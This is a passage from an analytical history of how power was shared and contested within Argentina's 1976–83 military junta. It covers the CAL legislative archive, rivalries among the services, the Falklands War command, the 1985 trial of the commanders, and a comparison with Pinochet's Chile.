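Counting the civilians in the first cabinet, one at Economy and one at Education, doesn't show how much power each had. Martínez de Hoz, the economy minister, was one of the most powerful people in the country. Canelo places him in a "stable core" that held the government together, along with Videla and the interior minister, Albano Harguindeguy. Martínez de Hoz and Harguindeguy were the only ministers who lasted the full five years of Videla's rule. When Viola later divided the economic portfolio into five, the number of civilian ministers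 rose, but the new economy minister had less power than Martínez de Hoz had.

An equal seat on the junta could also matter more than the offices below it. The air force had only one ministry after October 1978, but its commander had one of the junta's three votes. Canelo writes that the air force used its position to influence the long quarrel between the army and the navy, particularly under Videla. No other arrangement in Argentine history had given the air force that kind of influence.

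A list of which service held each office also doesn't show whom an official obeyed. An active officer depended on his commander for his next promotion, while a retired one had less to gain or lose, but the list counts both under their service. Castiglione found that retired officers filled more posts over time, which Canelo says may mean that the links between the government and the services were weakening. Personal loyalties could instead help maintain such links. Massera left the junta in 1978, but Canelo writes that in 1981 he still had influence over Social Action through its minister, Vice Admiral Carlos Lacoste.

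The rules placed an officer from each service in every ministry as a delegate, but this does not show that the delegates ever changed a minister's decision. Finding out would require records of particular decisions, including who objected and what happened next.

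## What Argentina's legislative files show about mutual vetoes

For one part of the Argentine regime, records survive of who objected to a decision and what happened next. The CAL kept a folder on every bill it received from late April 1976 to early December 1983, and the folders fill 36 metres of shelving in the national archive. *Una dictadura sin centro* (Bonvecchi and Simison, 2017) analysed them after the state declassified them. A folder can contain a ministry's first memo, later drafts, letters from business groups, minutes of meetings and the CAL's final report. Earlier historians had relied on interviews, the press and a few secret documents, which are most informative about the regime's best-known quarrels.

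### The path of a bill

In March 1979 Videla's government sent the CAL a bill to change how the nation shared tax revenue with the provinces. The government had to do this because the president could not legislate by decree. Bills could come from ministries or from the high command of any service, but the CAL could not propose its own.

A bill went first to one of eight subcommittees of middle-ranking officers. All three services had members on each subcommittee, and each service held the majority in about a third of them. The subcommittee advised on whether the bill was of "significant importance", and the plenary of nine senior officers decided. Minor bills went straight to the president for approval. Important bills went back to the subcommittee, which had 20 to 30 days to recommend approving, amending or rejecting them, or returning them to the executive. The plenary then had 30 to 40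 days to agree a final report by majority. The process could run past these deadlines if a service registered its dissent, because the plenary could then ask the subcommittee for a new report.

The provincial governors, who were officers appointed by the regime, wrote to and met with CAL members to argue against the revenue bill. Bonvecchi and Simison (2026) recount in *Legislating with the autocrat?* that the CAL rejected a crucial part of the bill in its final report, and the law was issued without it. Perez Quiroga (2026), reviewing their recent book in *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, describes what seems to be the same bill and writes that the air force used the CAL to reverse it. The air force had only three of the nine votes, so officers from at least one other service must have helped.

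If the president disagreed with the CAL's report, the junta decided. Even with the army commander on his side, he needed the vote of the navy or the air force.

### How often bills failed

About 23 per cent of the 2,150 bills that reached the CAL did not become law. Bonvecchi and Simison compare this with an average of 8 per cent for authoritarian governments between 1969 and 1999, taken from Sebastián Saiegh's *Ruling by Statute* (2011). On that comparison, Argentina's officers blocked their own government's bills almost three times as often as was usual in dictatorships.

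The two figures may not measure the same thing. Bonvecchi and Simison call the 23 per cent a rejection rate, but it covers every bill that did not become law. The CAL explicitly rejected only about 3 per cent. Saiegh's figure counts government "defeats", a term that Bonvecchi and Simison do not define. The comparison holds if a defeat means any bill that failed, but if it means an outright rejection, Saiegh's 8 per cent should be compared with the 3 per cent, and the CAL would seem unusually compliant.

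*Legislaturas y disputa por las políticas públicas en dictadura y democracia* (Simison 2023) offers a safer comparison because it applies the same measures to Brazil's Congress under military rule. It also gives figures for Argentina's elected Congress.

| Body reviewing government bills | Did not become law | Explicitly rejected | Changed, or changes proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL, 1976–83 | 23% | 3% | 49% |
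| Brazil's Congress, 1964–85 | 8% | 1.35% | 43% |
| Argentina's Congress, 1984–2007 | 42% | no figure | 25% |

By every measure, the CAL obstructed the executive more than Brazil's Congress did. But Brazil's presidents could also issue decree-laws, and these outnumbered the executive bills that Congress debated. Presidents could use decree-laws to keep contentious measures away from Congress, which would have made the bills they did send easier to pass. Argentina's elected Congress let more government bills die than the CAL had but changed fewer, so the CAL's officers seem to have preferred rewriting bills to killing them.

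Most of the bills that failed were never formally rejected. Of 2,150 bills, roughly 495 failed, but only about 65 (3 per cent) were formally rejected. According to Simison (2026), in *Cuáles son las leyes que la dictadura aprobó y aún están vigentes*, 79 per cent of the bills that the CAL endorsed became law in some form, against 14 per cent of those it opposed. The totals don't explain why a fifth of the endorsed bills failed. A minister may have lost interest in some, or a commander may have objected in private.

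The totals also include routine business. Of the almost 1,620 laws the process produced, at least 630 dealt with narrow matters such as land transfers or cancelled debts, and more than 140 granted pensions to particular people. The archive's catalogue, Ministerio del Interior's *Comisión de Asesoramiento Legislativo*, lists files from 1982 on a trade agreement with Portugal and an agreement among five provinces about the Colorado River. Officers would rarely have had reason to veto such measures, so the 23 per cent figure probably understates the conflict over bills they cared about.

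### Money and the provinces

Many of those bills concerned money. The budget subcommittee received 463 bills, and the CAL recommended approving 84 per cent of the important ones, four-fifths of them with changes. The pattern was similar for the 155 bills that affected how the nation and the provinces shared money or power. The CAL classed 83 per cent of these as important, compared with 59 per cent of the budget subcommittee's.

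Later laws of the same regime also modified more of the provincial measures, 29 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the budget subcommittee's bills and 6 per cent of all bills. Narrow laws, such as a pension for one person, rarely need amending and so lower the overall figure, but leaving out all of the roughly 770 would raise it only to about 9 per cent, even if the regime never amended any of them. Bonvecchi and Simison take the repeated changes as a sign of conflict, both among the services and with the executive. Some may have been ordinary updates, since revenue-sharing rules need adjusting more often than most laws, and the count does not separate these from changes caused by conflict.

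### A dictatorship without a centre

Bonvecchi and Simison call the regime a "dictatorship without center", meaning that nobody in it could impose a general direction. The junta was formally the centre, but it was divided into factions. A bill became law only when enough services or factions supported it. The governors were supposed to carry out the centre's policies in the provinces, but they seem to have lobbied the centre on the provinces' behalf instead.

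A companion article, *Legislative Institutions and Performance in Authoritarian Regimes* (Bonvecchi and Simison 2017), argues that legislatures have more influence where several people share executive power, because those people have more to lose by ignoring the legislature. It contrasts such regimes with Spain under Franco, who rejected most of the 44 amendments that members of the Cortes proposed to a bill on taxes and spending in November 1957.

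The commanders appointed the CAL's members and could replace them at will. Simison and Bonvecchi argue that a commander who purged his delegation still risked upsetting the balance inside his own service, because the high commands were themselves divided. They are answering the simpler view that the members were delegates who passed on orders. Simison acknowledges that scholars usually do not count the CAL as a legislature because of how its members got their seats.

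CAL members probably had some freedom, within limits that their commanders set. On important bills, the junta accepted 82 per cent of the CAL's recommendations. This figure is weak evidence of independence, since obedient delegates would also have recommended what their commanders wanted. It also includes bills on which everyone agreed, so it does not measure how often the junta backed the CAL against the president. The 18 per cent that the junta rejected are more informative. The three services had equal weight in both bodies, and both decided ordinary bills by majority, so the junta should almost never have overruled delegates who simply followed orders. Commanders may sometimes have changed their minds or traded one bill for another, but this is unlikely to explain the rejection of nearly one recommendation in five.

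The regime passed more than 200 laws a year, so its many vetoes did not leave it unable to govern, contrary to another claim in the older literature. García Holgado writes of the "absolute failure" of the regime's project to found a new political order, and that narrower judgement is fair.

Novaro (2026), in *Una dictadura sin dictadores*, accepts that the officers consistently followed their own rules, even in crises. Almost all earlier work, including to some extent his own, had treated the regime as chaotic. He disagrees with Bonvecchi and Simison about the factions. They identify four: hard-liners, neoliberals, supporters of state-led development, and soft-liners who wanted a dialogue with civilians. In their theory, officers share power when each faction is united and has a strong organisation behind it, because no faction can then dominate the rest. Novaro answers that none of the four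 lasted the whole period and that many senior officers changed sides from one issue to the next. In his view, the officers kept the rules because their factions were weak and they feared an open fight.

The disagreement also affects the statistics. Bonvecchi and Simison report that rejections and amendments increased with the number of factions, a count they take from existing histories of the regime. If alignments shifted as much as Novaro believes, it is hard to know how many factions there were at any one time.

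### Effects on economic policy

Martínez de Hoz, the economy minister, saw the CAL as a source of "problems" for his programme. His team hurried through an initial package of measures in the regime's first month, before the CAL had formed. Later it could not avoid the CAL, though a minister who expected a veto could still decide not to send a bill. Unsent bills have no folder, which is another reason the failure rate may understate the power of the veto.

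The fate of Law 21.526, on financial institutions, helps to explain the team's haste. Martínez de Hoz called it a "small revolution". A special committee of officials and private-sector representatives drafted the bill, and its CAL folder is more than a thousand pages long. Private banks complained that the state already guaranteed deposits at the publicly owned Banco de la Nación but not at private banks. The final law gave financial institutions an unlimited deposit guarantee, free of charge. Such a guarantee gives depositors little reason to care whether their bank is lending recklessly. Simison counts it among the CAL's central changes to the bill and writes that it directly affected the regime's economic performance.

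Some bills caused little dispute in the CAL. In 1976 the regime combined five bills into Law 21.342, which barred the executive from intervening in rents in future. The CAL hardly changed the text, and the folders contain no sign that any interest group took part.

When businesses did object, they went to the CAL as well as the ministries. Bonvecchi and Simison mapped the contacts in the budget subcommittee's folders and found the CAL more central than the economic officials. They add that businesses could still have had more influence through the executive, since the folders record meetings and letters but not how persuasive each one was.

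Novaro finds a paradox in this lobbying, because the officers who claimed to be stopping Martínez de Hoz from serving private interests let him promote particular business deals and obstructed his more general reforms. He failed to cut public spending, deregulate major industries or end the special regimes that favoured powerful sectors. Officers had divided power partly to keep any one group from capturing economic policy, but the division gave lobbies more places to protect their privileges. The minister then relied more heavily on opening the economy to imports and on an overvalued currency to fight inflation.

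Reform of state-owned companies also stalled, but the CAL's part in that is less clear. Novaro writes that the government that took office in late 1981 put off any such reform until further notice. The executive made that choice itself, and Novaro does not describe the CAL rejecting a privatization.

Bonvecchi and Simison conclude in *Cómo gobernó la dictadura* that the rules and practices of shared power doomed all the regime's projects. This blames the rules too much. As Novaro points out, the Argentine officers had copied them from Chile and Brazil, where the results were very different.

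### What the vetoes left alone

The regime's campaign of abduction, torture and murder met no comparable obstruction. The junta imposed the first repressive laws at the time of the coup, before the CAL existed, and the CAL merely ratified them afterwards. Later ones included Laws 21.460 and 21.461, which Simison lists among the legal instruments of repression. Judging by their numbers, they followed the September 1976 law that created the Planning ministry. By then the CAL had been at work for months and had the power to object, but the laws went into force.

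Most of the regime's violence required no legislation. An extract from a book on the regime, Perfil's *Vaciamiento del poder*, describes secret detention centres, the theft of newborn babies and flights from which the perpetrators threw living prisoners into the sea. They also destroyed the evidence. No ministry drafted a bill for any of this, so no subcommittee reviewed it and the CAL opened no file on it. A historian who read only the CAL's archive would learn about the committees' quarrels but miss the regime's worst crimes.

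A law needed support from more than one service, but the regime divided command over repression by territory, giving each zone and subzone commander authority over his own area. Because the zones followed the army's corps areas, generals such as Carlos Suárez Mason of the First Corps and Luciano Menéndez of the Third directed the clandestine campaign as well as regular troops. Both were hard-liners, the faction that Novaro regards as having the most military power.

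Repression probably added to that power, and according to Canelo it had already helped the hard-liners gain the Planning ministry. A president who relied on the corps commanders to carry out repression would also have found it hard to discipline them. The rivalry between Menéndez and Suárez Mason did not protect the people they held, because neither could veto what the other did in his own zone.

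## Argentina's power struggles from 1977 to 1983

For the regime's first 28 months, Videla broke the fourth-man rule by commanding the army and sitting on the junta while he was president. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) writes that the president could be a serving or retired officer, but the regulations Canelo quotes required retirement. The commanders made a special exception for Videla, which they would hardly have needed if the rules had allowed a serving officer.

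### Videla's three posts and the fourth man

In late 1975, before the coup, the services broadly agreed that Videla should be president but disagreed over whether he should also remain commander of the army. The army argued that the economic crisis, the guerrillas and the danger of general strikes required one man to head both the government and the army. Massera and the navy's Council of Admirals replied that this would destroy the equality of the services. The air force sided with the navy at first but then gave way, and the navy followed. In return, the army accepted a clause stating that the arrangement was exceptional and would end when the emergency did.

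The clause set no end date for the exception, and nobody outside the three services could rule on whether the emergency was over. By the end of 1976 Videla and his interior minister, Harguindeguy, were announcing that the guerrillas were almost beaten, which weakened their case for the exception. Massera demanded that Videla give up one of his posts. García Holgado, relying on a 1987 study by the political scientist Andrés Fontana, counts ten meetings of the high commands (the senior generals, admirals and brigadiers) between 11 February and 1 March 1977. The generals refused to end the exception, the air force wanted a fourth man as president eventually, and the navy wanted one at once. Massera threatened to take the navy out of the government. In May the commanders postponed the question to December, and in December to March 1978.

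The army's generals had their own reason to want Videla out of the army command, since his retirement would open the way for promotions. In the second half of 1977 they agreed to support him for another term as president if he left the army, but their support was limited. According to Novaro and Palermo's *La dictadura militar (1976-1983)*, the president's staff drew up a detailed political timetable that assumed Videla would govern until 1983. In March 1978 the generals struck out all its practical steps and rejected any "personalist" deviation, although Videla was still their commander.

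The high commands of all three services met from 27 to 29 April 1978, in a meeting later known as the Junta Grande. Massera sought the presidency. He needed the support of the army's hard-liners, who disliked Videla, but they also opposed the elections that Massera hoped to win, and he failed to build a majority. On 2 May the junta gave Videla a new term starting on 1 August and required him to leave the army command. The other two commanders were also to retire. Fontana calls the junta's decision "merely a rubber stamp" for what the high commands had already settled.

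The commanders therefore enforced the fourth-man rule more than two years late. The navy kept complaining, but it got its way only once the army's generals also wanted Videla to go. The generals then put limits on Viola, his successor as head of the army. According to the memoirs of Reynaldo Bignone, the regime's last president, they narrowly preferred Viola to the hard-liner Suárez Mason. Viola had to promise to retire at the end of 1979, after less than half the normal term, and to leave the existing generals in place.

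| Period | President | Army commander | Same man? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1976 to July 1978 | Videla | Videla | Yes |
| August 1978 to December 1979 | Videla | Viola | No |
| January 1980 to March 1981 | Videla | Galtieri | No |
| March to December 1981 | Viola | Galtieri | No |
| December 1981 to June 1982 | Galtieri | Galtieri | Yes |
| July 1982 to December 1983 | Bignone | Cristino Nicolaides | No |

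The president held all three posts for about 34 of the regime's 92 months.

Videla beat Massera by giving dozens of senior officers a say in who would rule. The officers kept that say and could now block major decisions. García Holgado argues that this held the services together in a crisis but made decisions harder to reach. Argentina's commanders could not commit their own services to a decision just by voting for it in the junta.

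### Massera's private use of the navy

Massera had headed the navy since December 1973 and wanted to be president, first of the military regime and then of an elected government. The charter was supposed to prevent such personal bids for power, but its division of offices gave him much of what he needed for one, since the navy held the foreign and welfare ministries.

The navy used its control of the foreign ministry against Videla. Videla had sent Héctor Hidalgo Solá, a civilian politician, to Caracas as ambassador. When Hidalgo Solá met Argentine exiles there, the navy's foreign minister demanded his resignation, and Videla had to intervene to save his job. Massera vetoed the only Peronist on Videla's list of ambassadors. Videla gave up his ambassador in Washington to calm the navy, but this did not work. The foreign ministry withheld all cooperation from his first important foreign trip,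 to Venezuela in May 1977. A year later the navy tried to stop him from attending the new pope's inauguration, and he threatened to resign.

Massera also had a political office inside the navy's headquarters. The navy had locked up Peronist politicians and union leaders on two ships on the day of the coup. Massera visited some of them and offered to free them if they helped him become president. He planned a Party of Social Democracy, although the regime had suspended party activity. On tours abroad in August 1977 and April 1978, he told exiled Peronists and European social democrats that Videla and the army were responsible for the illegal repression.

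The navy was then running one of the largest secret prisons in the country, at its Mechanics School (ESMA) in Buenos Aires. By the usual estimate, naval task groups held about 5,000 people there and murdered most of them. The victims included labour militants who had challenged the established union leaders, and Novaro and Palermo write that Massera expected those leaders to support him politically in return. Survivors later testified that officers forced some prisoners to prepare press summaries and other documents for Massera's political project.

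On 18 July 1977 Hidalgo Solá disappeared in Buenos Aires. Novaro and Palermo write that all the signs pointed to the navy's task groups and to Suárez Mason, the army corps commander who was working with Massera against the president. Confidential government papers included warnings that officers were now using disappearances against one another. Novaro and Palermo think Videla and Viola's feeble reaction encouraged Massera to continue.

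The charter had no rule for a case in which a commander kidnapped a member of the president's government. President Videla could appeal to the junta, but Massera, the navy's commander, sat on it. The courts could not help because the regime had destroyed their independence. Videla could have sent soldiers to search the Mechanics School, but that would have risked a battle between the army and the navy. Any serious inquiry into the navy's secret prison there would also have raised questions about the army's own prisons. Each commander's control of his service, which protected him from the president, also let him carry out such a kidnapping without punishment.

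The rotation of commanders did more to stop Massera. He retired in September 1978 under the April settlement, after two and a half years on the junta, and lost the navy's money, staff and intelligence service. His successor, Armando Lambruschini, was more favourable to Videla and by 1979 was keeping his distance from Massera. Peronists and union leaders lost interest in Massera once he no longer commanded the navy. He had a newspaper, *Convicción*, and kept attacking the government almost daily, but he never again threatened Videla's position. The term limit worked well because nearly all his power came from his command, and it would have done less against an officer with his own party or fortune.

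### The removal of Viola and Galtieri's three posts

Viola was due to retire at the end of 1979 and needed a successor he could trust. In September General Menéndez, a leading hard-liner, rebelled in Córdoba and had to retire at once. Suárez Mason hurt his chances of succeeding Viola by failing to support him clearly during the rebellion. Viola chose Leopoldo Galtieri, who seemed the general least likely to overshadow him.

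The services then fought from April to October 1980 over who should succeed Videla as president. All three commanders had to agree on the choice, and senior naval officers opposed Viola, especially Jorge Anaya, the chief of the naval staff. Viola won and took office in March 1981. He was the regime's first president to start as a true fourth man, with no troops and no vote on the junta.

Viola lasted less than nine months as president. In November he went on sick leave, and on 11 December the junta dismissed him, the first time it had used that power. Galtieri held the army's vote and Anaya, by then head of the navy, held the navy's. The junta followed the charter, which required three votes to dismiss a president and gave Viola none. Canelo also blames the economic crisis, Viola's political isolation and his weak authority among the officers, so a more successful president might have survived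 the same junta.

Galtieri then took the presidency and kept the army command and his junta seat. Canelo notes that the officers called this another "exception". The charter had stopped a president from dominating the junta, but it allowed a junta member to vote a president out and take his place. That gave every commander a motive to find fault with the president.

The navy had spent two years trying to stop Videla from serving as both president and army commander, but in December 1981 it let Galtieri hold both posts. Histories of the Falklands War often attribute this to a bargain in which Anaya, the navy's commander, supported Galtieri in return for his agreement to take the islands. This is plausible, since the navy had long wanted the operation, but the bargain would have been private and is hard to prove. Whatever the navy's reason, the fourth-man rule depended on another service being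 willing to fight for it.

Galtieri held the three posts for under six months. Argentina's garrison in the islands surrendered on 14 June 1982, and within days the army's generals forced him out as army commander and president. As a junta member he could have vetoed his dismissal as president, but his junta seat came with the command of the army, so the veto was useless once his generals refused to follow him.

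### The army appoints Bignone alone

The junta now had to choose a president for the fifth time and could not agree. Canelo quotes the services' statements of 22 June. The navy had proposed a civilian or, as its second choice, a retired officer. The air force wanted a civilian who would govern on lines agreed with the country's representative groups. The army insisted on Bignone, a retired general.

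Bignone matched the navy's second choice, at least on paper, so the admirals were probably objecting to the army's conduct as well as to the man. The army answered that the charter required a retired senior officer. This was correct, but the army had ignored the same rule for Videla and Galtieri. It now used the fourth-man rule to justify breaking the unanimity rule, which was the smaller services' main protection.

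Neither the navy nor the air force tried to stop Bignone from taking office. The navy stopped taking part in running the regime. The air force also withdrew from political leadership, though its commander kept his junta seat for defence, security and other matters of great national importance. Governors, ministers, ambassadors and company directors resigned in a wave. *La Nación*, which had welcomed the coup in 1976, titled its editorial "The end of the Process". The two services were ready to punish the army only by withdrawing, and in doing so they lost their remaining influence while the army governed alone.

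A new Statute, published in the official gazette on 13 September 1982, formalized the army's control. Article 3 gave the army "the political leadership of the State". The army's commander-in-chief would name the president and could replace him when the commander thought that reasons of State made this advisable. In 1976 both decisions had needed three votes. The new article also used the word "citizen" where the old rules had required a senior officer, so the commander could have chosen a civilian, as the other services had wanted in June.

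The junta had three members again that month, but only Nicolaides, the army commander, still had a say in who governed. On paper, he had more power over the presidency than any single officer had held since the coup, but he had little left to control, because the army had already promised to hand over power by early 1984 and Bignone's task was to negotiate the military's exit.

### Separate commands in the Falklands War

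The three commanders had also directed the Falklands War as a committee. In December 1982 the junta asked six retired officers, two from each service, to examine how the leadership had performed. The group, chaired by General Benjamín Rattenbach, delivered its report in September 1983. The press published much of it that November, but the government did not officially release it until 2012.

The inquiry found that the services had prepared badly for the war and coordinated too little during it. The junta had planned to land later in 1982 but brought the date forward to 2 April after a confrontation with Britain over South Georgia, before anyone had a proper plan for holding the islands against a British fleet. Vice Admiral Juan José Lombardo commanded the South Atlantic theatre, but the air force's main strike force on the mainland answered to an air force command outside his control. The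 commanders did not set up a joint operations centre on the mainland until late May, after British troops had landed at San Carlos.

The inquiry gave Galtieri's handling of reinforcements as another example. He visited the islands on 22 April and decided to send a further army brigade, the Third Infantry Brigade, without proper consultation. Its men came from the subtropical north-east, and much of their heavy equipment never reached them. Their arrival gave the garrison more soldiers to feed when its supply line was already failing. The inquiry also criticised the navy for keeping its surface fleet close to the coast after a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May. The aircraft and the garrison had to fight largely without the fleet.

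The junta's design plausibly explains some of this. The commanders had given the junta the president's constitutional role as head of the armed forces, so nobody stood above the three of them. An admiral who wanted to protect his ships could refuse a risk that a common superior might have ordered him to take. But the Argentine services had a history of poor cooperation under civilian presidents too, and the fleet stayed away partly because it had no good defence against nuclear submarines. Haste and a bad guess about Britain's reaction probably did as much damage as the separate commands.

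The Rattenbach commission recommended that the commanders be tried in military courts. In 1986 the armed forces' highest court sentenced Anaya to fourteen years in prison for his conduct of the war, Galtieri to twelve and the air force's Basilio Lami Dozo to eight. A civilian court later gave each of them twelve years, and President Carlos Menem pardoned them in 1989.

### How the 1985 court divided the guilt

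The trial for the regime's crimes against Argentines came first. Nine commanders from the first three juntas were tried by the federal appeals court in Buenos Aires, which heard more than 800 witnesses between April and August 1985. The prosecutors, Julio César Strassera and Luis Moreno Ocampo, argued that the members of each junta shared responsibility for what all three services had done. The judges did not accept this argument, which would have made an air force commander responsible for murders at the navy's Mechanics School.

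The judges found that the commanders had secretly adopted a criminal method of fighting, and that abduction, torture and killing followed much the same pattern across the country. But they held that each commander had kept effective command of his own service and had given its orders himself, so they judged him on the crimes that prosecutors could prove against that service during his time in command.

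| Commander | Service | Time on the junta | Judgment of 9 December 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videla | Army | 1976–78 | Life |
| Massera | Navy | 1976–78 | Life |
| Agosti | Air force | 1976–79 | 4 years 6 months |
| Viola | Army | 1978–79 | 17 years |
| Lambruschini | Navy | 1978–81 | 8 years |
| Omar Graffigna | Air force | 1979–81 | Acquitted |
| Galtieri | Army | 1979–82 | Acquitted |
| Anaya | Navy | 1981–82 | Acquitted |
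| Lami Dozo | Air force | 1981–82 | Acquitted |

Videla, Massera and Agosti, the members of the first junta, had signed the same founding act and held equal votes, but Agosti was sentenced to less than five years because the court convicted him only of torture and robbery. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions and slightly shortened Viola's and Agosti's sentences. In December 1990 President Menem pardoned the men still in prison, but courts later struck down the pardons of Videla and Massera.

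The judgment is strong evidence that the commanders did not run one another's forces, but weaker evidence about what they agreed among themselves. A criminal court needs proof that a particular man controlled a particular crime, and without it will acquit even where a historian might think joint planning likely. The judges acquitted the members of the last junta because they lacked proof against those men in the cases before them.

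### Did power-sharing survive?

Argentina's officers mostly succeeded in preventing a strongman from emerging. Videla, Massera, Viola and Galtieri each wanted more power or more time than he got. Videla was not a strongman even while he held three posts, since his generals rewrote his plans and eventually made him leave the army. After September 1982 the other commanders could no longer veto Nicolaides's choice of president, but the government whose army he commanded was preparing to leave power.

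It is harder to say how much of this the charter achieved. Rivalry among generals seems to have restrained the presidents more than equality among the services did. The army's leadership supported every change in which a president lost one of his posts, in 1978, 1981 and 1982. The navy and air force never jointly forced the army to give up something its senior officers were determined to keep. The closest case was the fourth-man dispute, when pressure from the navy probably made Videla leave the army command sooner than he otherwise would have.

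The power-sharing rules held up less well. The commanders rotated regularly and kept their equal seats, but they twice suspended the fourth-man rule for an army commander, for a total of over a third of the regime's life. They kept to the unanimity rule through the long quarrel over Viola but abandoned it in the week after a military defeat. The regime did worst on the third test, length of rule, and its divided command helped lose the war that brought it down.

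### Whose word the histories rest on

Fontana's study, Novaro and Palermo's history and García Holgado's thesis all describe private bargaining, and they rely heavily on press reports and the later accounts of officers, who had reasons to shape the story. At the trial, an air force commander could help himself by stressing how little he knew about the other services. Bignone complained in his memoirs that regular changes of commander, which the regime had adopted to prevent personal rule, damaged its coherence. He may be right, but he was one of the younger generals who had backed Viola, and he blames the rules for failures that were partly his colleagues' fault.

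Videla's reputation as a moderate needs the same caution, because he headed the army that carried out most of the killings. Avenburg writes in *Una dictadura fragmentada* that the government deliberately presented him as a man struggling to contain the security forces' "excesses", so that the junta would not seem responsible for the kidnappings. Civilian politicians also had a reason to believe he was a moderate, since it excused their dealings with him. The story was convincing because Videla did quarrel with the hard-liners, but those quarrels were about elections, unions and the economy.

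The junta's secret minutes, found in the basement of the air force's headquarters in 2013, are a useful check because the commanders did not write them for a court or a publisher. If each of the 280 sets records one meeting, the junta met about three times a month from the coup to the return of civilian rule, which suggests that it was more than a façade. But three rivals had to accept the wording of the minutes, and the generals, admirals and brigadiers settled the fourth-man dispute in their own meetings, not in the junta. The minutes therefore cannot show how a commander won over his officers before he voted.

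## What the Chilean junta's records show about Pinochet

Soon after the coup of September 1973, Pinochet said publicly that he would not head the junta for good and that the post would pass to the commanders of the navy and the air force. The four commanders had agreed at their first meeting that the presidency would rotate, with short terms. García Holgado calls this a "gentlemen's agreement", and the commanders never wrote it into a decree. Pinochet kept the post until March 1981, and Leigh of the air force never held it. Merino of the navy took over from Pinochet, but by then the junta was only a legislature and Pinochet was President of the Republic.

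Pinochet was not the obvious choice to lead the junta first. Leigh had commanded his service longer, and he and Merino had led the planning of the coup, which Pinochet joined only two days beforehand. The commanders said they chose him because the army was the oldest service, but the real reason was probably the army's size and control of territory.

### The rules of 1973 to 1976

Chile's commanders had no recent experience of military government and had to work out their rules while governing, whereas Argentina's negotiated their charter before they seized power. The lawyers who wrote the Chilean junta's first decree law had only the founding document of a 1932 junta to work from. The decree gave the junta the "Supreme Command of the Nation". Barros (2002) notes in *The Constitution of the Exception* that this phrase had no precedent in Chilean constitutional law and did not specify how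 the services would share power.

The table lists the main rules in order, drawing on García Holgado and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Constituent power is the power to make or change a constitution.

| Rule | Date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decree Law 1 | September 1973 | Created the junta, with Pinochet as its president |
| Decree Law 128 | November 1973 | Claimed executive, legislative and constituent power for the junta; required every member's signature on decree laws |
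| Decree Law 527 | June 1974 | Gave executive power to Pinochet; required unanimity in the junta |
| Decree Law 788 | December 1974 | Turned every earlier decree law that conflicted with the 1925 constitution into an amendment to it |
| Decree Law 806 | December 1974 | Made Pinochet President of the Republic |
| Decree Law 991 | 1975 | Set up commissions to review bills |
| Decree Law 1640 | 1976 | Exempted junta members from the normal rules on retirement |
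| New constitution | In force March 1981 | Gave Pinochet eight more years as president; kept the junta as the legislature |

At first the four men decided everything together, which proved slow. Leigh and Merino wanted clearer procedures and some separation between executive and legislative work. Pinochet also wanted a separation, but with himself running the executive and the army dominating the junta. In the first half of 1974 an advisory committee that answered to him, mostly army officers, drafted a statute that would have ended the rotation and set no limit on his term. It would also have replaced unanimity with majority voting and given him a casting vote. He would then have needed only one ally to pass any law, because he could break a tie.

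Leigh and Merino refused to replace unanimity with majority voting. Decree Law 527 made Pinochet head of the executive but did not let him appoint or retire the other commanders, a power Chile's civilian presidents had held under the 1925 constitution. A junta member would leave only through death, resignation or absolute incapacity, and the remaining members would choose his successor. Pinochet's advisers thought he had limited his own power, because he now needed his colleagues' agreement even to appoint a minister. Majority voting was probably the most important plan the other commanders blocked, since under it no single commander could have blocked later plans.

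Pinochet had more success in December, when he wanted the title of President of the Republic. He called Leigh to an urgent meeting, and by the time Leigh arrived, the other three had signed the draft of Decree Law 806. Leigh could have refused under the unanimity rule, but they appealed to the unity of the armed forces and he gave way. Using a veto alone, against three men who had already signed, was much harder than the rule implied.

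Leigh and Merino had been pressing for better legislative procedures since July 1974. Several of the navy's bills had come back heavily altered, and the two commanders had twice blocked attempts by the army-dominated advisory committee to become the only channel between the ministries and the junta. In 1975 the junta issued a decree creating three legislative commissions, each under one of its members, and a fourth for defence with representatives of all four forces. Every commission received every bill, had time to study it and could consult its own lawyers and economists. Leigh approved the decree at once. He had suffered most from the old practice, in which a colleague would present a finished text and demand his signature, citing an emergency.

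Decree Law 1640 then let all four men stay for life. Merino commanded the Chilean navy from the day of the coup until 1990, so Pinochet could not count on him retiring. In Argentina, by contrast, Massera lost most of his influence when his term on the junta ended.

### Pinochet's hold on the army

While Pinochet bargained with the other commanders, he removed his rivals in the army. Ten days after the coup, a decree law suspended the boards that ruled on army officers' promotions and appeals. In December, another decree gave the commander-in-chief alone the right to promote or retire officers. Pinochet increased the number of generals, and the new ones owed their rank to him.

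He also got rid of the generals who had organised the coup and might have claimed credit for it. Three of them retired within a year. Oscar Bonilla, the most charismatic, died in an air crash in March 1975. Sergio Arellano, the coup's main organiser inside the army, left in January 1976, and Javier Palacios, who had captured the presidential palace, left in November 1977. García Holgado quotes Genaro Arriagada, a Chilean political analyst, who judged that Pinochet never again had an equal among the army's generals. Pinochet was more secure than any army commander in Argentina after 1976.

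In August 1974 the junta gave its other members the same control over their own officers. This made each service more obedient to its commander and harder for Pinochet to gain influence within. It also meant Chile had no equivalent of the meetings of generals, admirals and brigadiers that decided so much in Argentina. When Leigh consulted his generals about politics, the other junta members objected.

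Chile had no 33 per cent rule either. Officers held about half of all ministerial posts over the life of the regime, and 55 per cent of those officers came from the army, 16 per cent each from the navy and the air force, and 12 per cent from the Carabineros. The army also ran 85 per cent of the regions. Ministries often had a minister from one service and a deputy from another, as in Argentina, but García Holgado thinks the deputy's role in Chile was to watch the minister for Pinochet. Officers in government posts took leave from their services and obeyed their superiors in the government, so an admiral at a ministry gave the navy little control over it.

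### The constitution of 1980

A commission of lawyers began work on a new constitution within two weeks of the coup, but its draft did not reach the junta until July 1980. Meanwhile, Pinochet tried again to take both executive and legislative power for himself. Barros finds that the navy and air force commanders stopped him, and that the constitution was the compromise that ended the dispute. Because the constitution hardly changed how the regime worked before 1989, opponents saw it as a device for keeping Pinochet in office. Barros sees the same continuity as a successful defence of the junta.

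*The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial, 2005) reports that Pinochet first proposed a presidential term of 16 years. The final constitution gave him eight, followed by a plebiscite on a single candidate for another eight, so he could stay until 1997 only if he won that vote. The regime held a plebiscite on the constitution in September 1980, with political parties banned, no electoral rolls and blank ballots counted as approval. It announced that 67 per cent had voted in favour.

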